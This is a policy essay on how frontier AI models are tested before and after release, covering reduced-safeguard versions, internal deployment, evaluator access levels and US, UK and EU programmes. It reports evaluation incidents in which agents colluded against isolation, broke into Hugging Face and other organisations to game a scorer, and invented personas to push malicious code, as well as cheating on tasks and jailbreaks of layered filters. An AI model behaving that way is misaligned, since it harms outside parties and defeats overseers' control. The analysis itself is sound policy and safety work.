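Besides fine-tuning a model, a user can delete some of its weights, store them at lower precision, merge the model with another, or train a new model on its answers. Casper and colleagues note that deleting weights, lowering their precision and merging models can weaken safety, but researchers have mostly tested safeguards against fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning has too many variations to test them all. A safeguard may work at one learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights, and fail at another. Testers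 also lack a common way to measure the strength of an attack. Some count training steps, while others measure tokens, computing power or effort, so a model that one laboratory calls resistant may be easy to attack by another's measure.

Few developers appear to test altered versions of their models. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, as of that October, and found such a test only in OpenAI's. The other developers may have run tests without publishing them. The US government reportedly exempts American open-weight models from its pre-release review, so the developer's own test may be the only one.

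Recent releases have left some time for testing. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 as a service for several days before it published the weights, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Two weeks might be too short for a full malicious fine-tuning study, but testers could remove the refusals and start training the model in the most worrying field. Z.ai also gave selected security partners early access. Any software flaws they found and fixed with the model's help will stay fixed, even though users can remove any refusals Z.ai added during those two weeks.

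## Why might companies say that testing the public version does not go far enough?

Testers have an obvious reason to retrain a model before its developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads it can do the same. The reason is less obvious for a chatbot, because its users never touch the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models they host, but both want outsiders to examine more than the public version. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for an American law, on 2 June, and Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) eight days later. The companies and their critics point to five kinds of risk that a test of the public version can miss.

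### Safeguards may fail after the test

Anthropic has explained in the most detail why testers should also get a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model with its refusals or filters weakened or removed. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic gave both organisations versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version, then adapt it to stronger defences. They could also use the versions without refusals to judge how harmful a jailbroken answer was. They found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign its defences instead of fixing a single weakness.

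Testing a version with reduced safeguards also shows how much harm the model could do if its filters fail. Suppose two chatbots each complete 3 of 100 simulated break-ins with their safeguards on, so a test of the public versions gives them the same score. With the safeguards off, one completes 10 and the other 60. If somebody publishes a jailbreak for both, the first company can probably wait a few days to repair its filter, while the second may need to take its model offline at once.

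A company could reply that no customer is getting the model that scored 60 with its safeguards off, and that it can repair a broken filter. Both points are true, but the answers UK AISI got with its universal jailbreaks were nearly as good as those from a model without safeguards. The score with safeguards off is therefore a fair estimate of what a good jailbreak would unlock until the company repaired the filter. Testers can use that score to decide how quickly the company must be able to detect and stop an attack, but it is much weaker evidence that the company shouldn't launch the chatbot.

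### Someone may steal the weights

Anthropic argues that theft can make a model dangerous even when the company's release of it is safe. A thief with the weights can do whatever a user of an open-weight model can. In the earlier notation, theft raises the worst case from W(chatbot, b) to W(open weights, b), even though the company never published the weights.

Companies can't fully prevent the theft of model weights, according to a report by RAND, an American research organisation. Blockchain News quotes the report as saying that security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic cited the report while revising its safety policy, so it had a reason to stress how hard the task is. Still, a company that expects to be targeted by a large state's spies can't assume that its weights are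 safe from theft.

Theft matters most while a model is new. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so someone who steals a year-old model may gain little over what they could have downloaded.

The best reply is that the risk of theft should be judged by testing the company's security. If every chatbot had to pass the test for open weights, companies couldn't sell any access to their strongest models, even though selling access is much safer than publishing the weights. A thief also needs the skill to break in and the hardware to run the model, which rules out most criminals unless someone who steals the file shares it.

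Anthropic's proposal takes roughly this approach. It would require developers to hire people to attack their systems regularly, including by posing as disloyal staff, and to tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. Government agencies might later run some of these exercises. Testing the model without safeguards would also help, because the worse it scores, the more the company should spend on protecting the weights.

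A rival can also copy part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. TechSpot reports that Anthropic built Fable 5 to detect users who collect large volumes of output for this purpose. Testers can check that defence through the ordinary product, since a rival using this method has only the access a customer has.

### The company uses the model before the public does

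A company's staff may use a new model for months before it goes on sale, often to write code or do research on the next model. OpenAI says in its blueprint that evaluations triggered by a release may not give governments enough visibility. It wants independent assessors to examine the largest developers periodically, including their "highly capable internal deployments" and how the developers monitor those deployments. The assessors would also measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

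The evidence for this gap has grown since June. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents took part. The attack harmed an outside organisation during a test that involved no customers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, called for a legal duty to notify the victim when a model breaks into another organisation's systems during development or evaluation.

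*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the law required testing only before public release, nobody would have to test a model that was never released. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

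A company might answer that it doesn't need to defend an internal model against thousands of anonymous criminals, because its staff are few, identified and bound by contract. That is a good reason to leave out some chatbot tests, but staff may give the model access to the company's source code, computers and training runs, which no chatbot user has. The main danger may also come from the model's own behaviour, and testing how often it refuses to help a bomb-maker would not detect that. Testers should instead give the model the tools and permissions that staff give it, then see whether it exceeds its instructions or interferes with monitoring.

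OpenAI has started to do something like this itself. Lehane says the company introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for its Astra model, to be completed before wider internal use. The evaluation checks whether the model pursues the goals people intend, and no outsider has to agree that the model passed. OpenAI also monitors the model's full record of work, including its written reasoning.

Anthropic's proposal relies on developers publishing risk reports at least every six months. The reports would cover every model a company serves to customers, plus any "substantially riskier" model it uses internally. Six months is a long time at the current pace, since Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and its second successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. A company could therefore use a model internally for five months and replace it with a newer one before the next report was due. Anthropic says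 the reports may need to become more frequent if progress speeds up.

### Selected customers may get a less restricted version

Some customers can use a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, to cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Some biology researchers also had access, according to TechSpot. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a wider programme, in which organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access. The public can use only Fable, so testing the public version would not cover how Mythos behaves without the missing safeguards or how Anthropic chooses who can use it.

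Companies have less reason to press this point because it concerns their own best customers, and outsiders have raised it instead. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that UK AISI had not tested it before release. The institute therefore missed the period when Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch.

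Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's June proposal clearly covers limited releases. OpenAI would require a government evaluation "before public release", but it is debatable whether a release to 100 approved companies counts as public. Anthropic would require a system card when a developer offers a model for "general access", which seems to exclude Mythos, though the six-monthly risk report would cover it. Anthropic published a joint system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even though no such law required it.

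The best defence of selective access is that vetting is itself a safeguard. A hospital's security team needs a model that will look for flaws in the hospital's software, and a filter meant for the whole world may get in its way. Vetting only works, though, if the approved customers keep their accounts secure. Suppose 200 organisations have access and each has a 1% chance a year of losing control of an account to a criminal. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one loses control is:

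1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

The percentages are invented, but they show why a test of this version should cover more than the model. Testers could apply for access under a false identity, or take over the account of a customer who has volunteered and see how much they can do before the company notices. Testing the model itself may take little extra work, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Testers who have examined Fable without its hacking safeguards already know much of what Mythos can do.

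### Better tools and prompts may come later

People keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate risk because they don't test versions trained for a specific dangerous task. The former employee praises OpenAI for committing to such tests but finds limited public evidence that it was carrying them out. One documented case is OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, described earlier, but that model was an open-weight release.

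A commenter on the essay goes further and says that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist when the model launches, because others will later connect it to better agent software. So even a company that tests every version it has will miss some that its customers eventually build.

One reason to retrain a chatbot during testing, even though its users can't, is that retraining can bring out abilities the model already has, as it did in the password experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues. If testers can bring out a skill with a little training, a user might later bring it out with a clever prompt. However, a model can also learn something new during training, and then the score would exaggerate what prompts alone could achieve.

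Retesting is the more direct answer, because a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts when the results get worse. Testers also need to allow for improvements between tests, and could base that allowance on experience. If six months of better tools raised the previous chatbot's score from 31 to 39, they might add eight points to the new chatbot's score before deciding whether it was too close to the limit. Eight points may be too few if newer models make better use of tools, so testers should update the allowance with each model.

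### What the two companies propose

OpenAI wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine the model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk of "the deployed system". It would set thresholds for retesting later versions, so that companies could still release small updates quickly. Separately, certified private assessors would periodically review internal use and security.

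The government would follow a narrower rule for its own purchases. Agencies could not use frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation, and evaluators would have to test those systems with their safeguards in place, not "the underlying model in isolation". This rule is consistent with the reviews of internal use, because an agency buying a chatbot for its staff needs to know about that chatbot, while Congress may need to know what OpenAI is running in its own offices.

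Anthropic's rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Each company would run the first tests itself. An independent evaluator with access to the company's most capable models would then publish a review of the company's conclusions about the risk, including whether it agreed with them.

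| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What decides whether a product is too risky | The deployed system, including safeguards | Models "as deployed", including active safeguards |
| How outsiders learn about internal models | Periodic assessments | Risk reports and an independent review |
| What the government can do after a bad result | Recommend changes | Seek fines, stop further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use |
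| What happens if the evaluation is unfinished | The company may launch if CAISI misses its deadline | The government may treat a missing evaluation as a violation |

Suppose testers find that a finished chatbot gives criminals serious help with hacking. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could recommend a stronger filter. The company would have to publish the findings and its response, but could still launch the chatbot. Under Anthropic's proposal, a government agency could seek to fine the company or ban its next models until it fixed the problem. The remedies Anthropic lists don't include routine approval before every launch, so the agency might act only after the chatbot's launch.

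Neither proposal would let the government stop a safe chatbot just because the model behind it is dangerous with its safeguards off. OpenAI would give CAISI no power to stop any release. Anthropic would allow penalties only if the risk was significant "even taking active safeguards into account". Both companies would therefore judge the product with its safeguards working, although they want governments to know about more than the public product.

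It is least clear what would happen if an internal model were dangerous. OpenAI's assessors would report it to CAISI, which would advise policymakers on whether to respond. Anthropic says that risk assessments should consider internal use, which it often describes as a kind of deployment. The agency might therefore be able to act against the company, but Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

Khan (2026) identifies a weakness in OpenAI's plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the blueprint. If CAISI misses its deadline because it has too little staff or computing power, the company can release the model anyway, so the rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests giving an overworked CAISI a limited extension instead. She estimates that a draft House bill would give CAISI about $100 million a year, ten times the budget that the Associated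 Press reported in November. Even with that money, CAISI would have to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more.

Anthropic's plan has the opposite danger, because the government could abuse the power to block models that Anthropic wants it to have. Anthropic therefore suggests possible limits, such as requiring the agency to go to court, or letting it act only on listed violations and not on its own estimate of the risk. Two days after Anthropic published these ideas, the government restricted Fable 5 by a letter that took effect at once, with few of the limits Anthropic had suggested.

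The companies have said more since June but have not settled their differences. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to both its most advanced models and their safeguards. In September, Lehane called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when companies should slow or stop development. He still pointed to the June blueprint as the way to achieve this, and did not propose letting CAISI block a release. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists alignment evaluations before deployment among OpenAI's demands. Lehane himself describes the check before internal use as something OpenAI already does, and doesn't ask Congress to require it.

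### The opposite complaint

Some developers worry that governments will test too much. If officials see that a model can plan a serious attack with its safeguards off, they may find it hard to approve the chatbot, however well its filters work. They could also leak the alarming result without mentioning that the safeguards were off. A company that expected this would have a reason to keep reduced-safeguard versions away from testers. This would help explain OpenAI's objection to judging a model in isolation.

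For open-weight models, the worst case is close to the conditions of public use, so a rule that counts "active safeguards" will favour a company that keeps its model on its own servers over one that releases the weights of an equally capable model. Lehane warns that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier, and that small developers should be exempt.

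Exempting small developers is fair if their models are far behind the best ones. Exempting a model just because it is open is harder to justify, since publishing the weights gives users more ways to misuse it. Some of the proposed rules would also be lighter for open-weight developers. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents depends on a company being able to see how people use its model, which an open-weight developer usually can't. An open model might therefore face a harder test before release but almost no monitoring duties afterwards.

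Each company's position also suits its business to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models with expensive safeguards, so they benefit when a test takes those safeguards into account. Khan points out that a federal rule against buying unevaluated systems could leave agencies with a short list of established suppliers. She compares the evaluation requirement to a tollbooth that a start-up would meet just as it reached the frontier. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening predictions as marketing.

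Self-interest is only part of the explanation. OpenAI publishes open-weight models as well as selling closed ones, so rules that burden open releases would hurt it too. Anthropic proposed penalties that could stop its own releases. It seems better to judge each proposal by who would do the test and what they could do with the result. On that basis, OpenAI's plan to let a company launch when CAISI is late needs a stronger defence than OpenAI has given.

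### A minimum or the whole duty?

Whether testing the public version is enough depends partly on what counts as a release. Staff and selected customers also use a company's models, with their own access and safeguards. A government could test the internal model as staff use it and the restricted version as approved customers use it. This would address most of the risk from internal use and selective access without treating every chatbot as if its weights were public.

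Theft is harder to fit into as-deployed testing, because the company never intended to give the thief access. Testing the product also can't show how much harm would follow if its safeguards later failed. As-deployed testing is therefore better seen as a minimum. It should carry the most weight in a decision about whether to sell a chatbot, but a government that relied on it alone would know too little to judge the company's security or plan for a serious jailbreak.

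If testers can add only one version to their tests, one with reduced safeguards is probably the best choice. With modest retraining, it can help them estimate what people could do with the model if they jailbroke or stole it, and how much more capable better tools might later make it. The government could use those results to demand faster fixes or stronger security, and refuse the release only if the company couldn't provide them.

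## What do government testers need from the company?

Only the company can make a reduced-safeguard version of a closed model, so testers have to ask for one. They also have to ask for time, and for information they couldn't get by questioning the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sorts these needs into access, information and time. More of one only partly makes up for a lack of another. Testers who know exactly what went into the training data may still miss a backdoor if they can't look inside the model, and testers who have a week won't get through a thousand pages of internal results.

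### Access and information

Testers with black-box access can send requests and read the answers, but they can't see how the model produces them. Within that limit, the company can still turn off the filters, let testers question a copy that was never trained to refuse, or show them the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and lets testers fine-tune it on their own data. They can also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model starts its answer to a dangerous question with "Sure" once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise refuses. A tester who only reads answers would probably need thousands of attempts to see this happen once, while a tester with log-probabilities can read the 0.01% from a single request.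 (The saving is smaller when a harmful answer could begin in many different ways.)

With white-box access, testers can examine and change anything inside the model and write their own rules for training it. They might look for internal signs that it is underperforming on purpose. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, no outside evaluator had tried this on a closed model by January 2026.

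It helps testers to know the product's settings, what the training data contains, how the safeguards are designed and what the company's own tests found. If testers know the system prompt, for example, they can check whether a chatbot avoided a question because it was instructed to. At a minimum, a company can give a yes-or-no assurance, as OpenAI did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. Anthropic went much further when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research, and let the reviewers use non-public material.

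The taxonomy combines these elements into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including copies without refusals or filters | System prompt, outline of the training data, details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
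| AL3 | Adds full access to the model's internals and filters | Adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The levels are an attempt to interpret the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define that term precisely. The taxonomy describes AL2 as "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today".

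### Matching the levels to the release

The taxonomy's recommended level rises with the size of the jump in ability, whatever the form of release. But the levels also fit the three access modes fairly well.

To test a chatbot as its users will have it, testers need only an ordinary account that works before launch, which is less access than AL1 provides. For a fine-tuning API, they need the fine-tuning access in AL2. The AI Evaluator Forum already recommends that testers get fine-tuning access whenever users will have it, which applies the matching principle to one access mode. But AL2 provides fine-tuning without the company's data screening, so testers also need the service that customers will use.

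For open weights, testers need the model access in AL3, because every user will have the same access. The company can give testers the weights before release.

Government testers often need more access to a served model than the public has, even just to predict what the public will do with it, because they have far less time. Four testers working eight hours a day for 20 days spend 640 hours in total. If a million users each spend one hour over the next few years trying to break the chatbot, they will spend more than 1,500 times as long.

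Deeper access lets testers get more out of each hour. Suppose a harmful request has to get past an input filter, the trained refusals and an output filter, and that a new trick has a 1 in 100 chance of beating each one, independently of the others. With public access, a tester sees only whether the whole attempt worked, which would take about a million tries on average:

100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000

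If the company lets the tester attack each layer separately, finding a trick for each takes about 300 tries:

100 + 100 + 100 = 300

The tester then has to combine the three tricks. Real safeguards aren't independent, and a trick that gets past one may trigger another, so the tester would save less time in practice. Still, testers with more access than the public could find in a month what the public might find in its second year.

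### Time, staff and computing power

Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is close to the 30-day window in the US executive order. Companies have often allowed less. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and no more than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reported second-hand that OpenAI had cut its testing time from several months to days.

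In a week, testers can run the tests they already have and try some familiar jailbreaks. They usually can't build a test for an ability they didn't expect, or rerun a test that broke. Under UK AISI's three-tier system, they would finish the automated tests and perhaps the first few days of manual attacks.

Extra testing time is less useful if testers lack the computing power to use it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with scores still rising at the highest budget.

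Testers also need people to read what the model did. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When reviewers excluded the successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about six hours.

All this is expensive for a small government body. METR used roughly $400,000 in API credits to investigate a single incident at OpenAI. That is 4% of the annual budget the Associated Press reported for CAISI, and serious fine-tuning could cost more. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had at least a million dollars for computing, or a tenth of CAISI's budget. So testers will often need the company to provide computing power. METR accepts free credits but no payment for such work. A government could do the same if the company agrees to the amount beforehand and can't reduce it when results look bad.

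### A version that stops changing

Companies keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so the version that testers receive may differ from the one the public will use. A longer test can make this problem worse, because the model may change considerably between the first day of testing and its release a month later.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and then the final launch candidates. This order is sensible because testers can do slow work on the early copies and repeat the most important tests on the final ones. But OpenAI described the safeguards it gave to UK AISI as "an early version", and early safeguards may have different weaknesses from the final ones.

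How much testers have to repeat depends on what the company changed. If it changed only the filters, they can keep their measurements of the unfiltered model's abilities and repeat the safeguard tests. If it trained the model further, both sets of results may be out of date, as the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests. A company could reasonably promise to freeze the model and its safeguards for the last week of testing and to list every change since the first copy it gave testers. It should also keep the tested version available after launch so others can check the results.

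### Keeping the access secure

Companies have good reasons to be careful about who gets this access. A dishonest tester could use a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a real attack. Log-probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, and a tester who works with several companies may pass one company's secrets to another. If a list of working jailbreaks leaked, criminals could use it.

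Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, studied private evaluators and identified seven kinds of security risk. Someone might steal the model, rebuild its abilities from its answers, tamper with it, get around its safeguards, expose it by accident, steal a tester's login, or keep access after the test ends. Most of these risks apply to government evaluators too.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a group reached the restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, apparently with a login stolen or borrowed from someone at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

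Most of the proposed remedies are ordinary security practice. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers fine-tune or inspect the model through a special API. It can issue accounts that expire, limit each tester's access to what the job requires, and log everything testers do. For the most sensitive material, testers can work in a supervised room at the company. Contracts can forbid testers to share what they learn, but a contract that also lets the company veto their conclusions would defeat the purpose of an outside test.

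A leak matters less for a planned open-weight release, because the company already intends to publish the weights. It would still do serious damage if the tests were going to show that the company shouldn't publish them.

### The July 2026 incidents

These remedies protect the model from people. In July, AI companies and testers discovered that they also had to keep the model from harming others during a test.

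The break-in at Hugging Face began with a hacking benchmark that OpenAI was running on tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and more than half of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that, by mistake, had no solution. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

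OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the test machines online. In the most damaging case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

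The same outside firm, Irregular, had built all of these tests and reported a similar incident with OpenAI models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore blames "the evaluation supply chain" more than the models. Anthropic took a similar view at first, but its fuller analysis in September found that the models had also reasoned badly and acted recklessly. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

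AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in the government institute's own tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' hacking filters to measure what the models could do at their best. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

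### Why tests stopped, and how they resumed

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble in its records. It concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the setup of the test environment, while running models without the filters that protect the public. Irregular paused its evaluations too. OpenAI (2026) promised on 4 August to review how it approves internet access and weaker safeguards for outside testers, but set no terms for restarting.

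By 31 August Anthropic had allowed external hacking tests of unreleased models to resume, on terms set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

- The test runs in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation.
- Testers first have the model look for weaknesses in that environment, offline and under close supervision.
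- They confirm that every task has a solution.
- The prompt states what the model may and may not attack.
- A live monitor alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes outside those limits.

Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to accept these terms, so they would presumably apply to CAISI and UK AISI. The terms are reasonable precautions, and checking that tasks have solutions also makes the scores more accurate. But a company that decides whether a government tester is careful enough can use that power to delay a test it doesn't want. A government could avoid this by setting its own standard and having an independent party check that its testers meet it.

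The ban on internet access may make a model look weaker than it is, because real attackers are online and the tested model can't download tools. Anthropic will consider exceptions if testers can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time, and is adding live monitoring and finer control over what agents can reach.

Testing the public version is safer for bystanders. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Testers therefore have a reason to do as much testing as they can with the safeguards on, and to turn them off only for questions they can't answer otherwise.

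Investigating an incident requires a different kind of access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR's team worked on site for six days over three visits. When the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI brought it back and provided more. However, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the text. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

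## Do current laws and government programmes test each kind of release?

No national law in the United States or Britain requires companies to submit new models for government testing. The European Union requires testing of the most powerful models but leaves most of it to the companies. No government sets a separate test for each kind of release, so the table shows how each set of rules applies to all three.

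| Rules or programme | Served model | Fine-tuning API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with five US companies | CAISI tests some models before release, often with reduced safeguards | CAISI's announcement doesn't mention it | The announcement doesn't mention them; CAISI tests Chinese models separately, usually after release |
| US review framework, August 2026 | Agencies review the most capable models if companies volunteer them | Press reports don't mention it | Exempt |
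| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | The company follows its own published safety rules | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The company tests, normally with outside evaluators | Same, allowing for attacks by fine-tuning | Same, allowing for attacks by fine-tuning |
| UK AISI | AISI tests by agreement with the company | No publicly known test before launch | AISI can download the weights and test them |

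### CAISI's agreements

The longest-running American programme rests on agreements between CAISI and five companies. NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated versions of their earlier agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI can test models before and after release and do related research. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some work can take place in classified settings.

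NIST mentions no penalty for a bad result. CAISI can tell the company what it found, and the company can then improve the model or leave it unchanged.

NIST reports more than 40 evaluations but doesn't say how many tested a model in the form the public would get. Companies often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, and NIST doesn't say how often CAISI also attacked the finished chatbot, or whether it has ever tested a fine-tuning service.

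The announcement does not exclude open-weight models, so Google or OpenAI, which both publish some, could submit one. Nvidia is not among the five companies, although it is a top American developer of open-weight models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

### How far the White House has restricted CAISI

On 9 June, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo relayed the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI's internal testing was due to continue.

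CAISI's later record fits that account only in part. In July it published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, Kimi K3. It does not appear to have published a full evaluation of an American model since the reported order. This may be because the pause mainly concerned American models, but the White House hasn't confirmed that. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The draft guidance CAISI released later that month describes how to run tests but doesn't assess any particular model.

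Some of the pressure to publish has come from the president's own party. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue working and publish its research as far as possible. He argued that the findings helped other researchers and helped businesses learn about security flaws in Chinese models. He did not object to the National Security Agency (NSA) testing models too, and wanted the two bodies to work together.

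CAISI may also have lost some independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. One director lasted only days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

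If CAISI doesn't publish, outsiders can't check whether it tested the right version. A statement that a model "passed" could refer to the chatbot with every filter running or to a copy with no filters, and a reader would draw very different conclusions from each.

### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

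The second was a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order's tests cover only hacking. CAISI's remit also includes biological and chemical weapons, so a company that joined the new review but had no agreement with CAISI could release a model without any federal test in those two areas.

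The 30 days also end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a company gives a model to agencies on 1 March and to hospitals and banks on 31 March, then opens a chatbot on 1 June. The agencies would have finished their review two months before the chatbot opened, perhaps before the company had built its filters. They would have learned something about the model's abilities but nothing about the chatbot's safeguards.

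A bad result has no automatic consequence. The order states that it doesn't authorise any requirement for a licence or approval to develop, publish, release or distribute a model. The government could try to persuade the company to wait, or use another law.

The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. These centres already hold security clearances and don't depend on AI companies for money. Adding an assessor would take time, though, and there is little to spare in a 30-day review.

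### The unpublished framework

Officials presented the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August but didn't plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no official text appears to have come out since. Most public information about it comes from people who attended the briefings.

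According to Axios' sources, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but it defines neither condition clearly. Agencies must keep the models in highly secure environments and log who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, rather than a single testing office.

At the same briefings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. This is the closest American policy comes to testing models as deployed. It would let agencies attack something like the real filters, but it is hard to reconcile with the order's timetable if trusted partners get the model months before everyone else. A company could solve this by submitting the model a second time, shortly before the public launch, for a few days of safeguard testing.

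The administration has defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing. There is good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them. But Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has requested a copy of the framework under freedom-of-information law.

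The secrecy may also mean that agencies see fewer models. Companies that missed the briefings may not volunteer because they know too little about the process, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). A start-up whose model had suddenly become very good at hacking might not know that the government wanted to test it.

### The exemption for open-weight models

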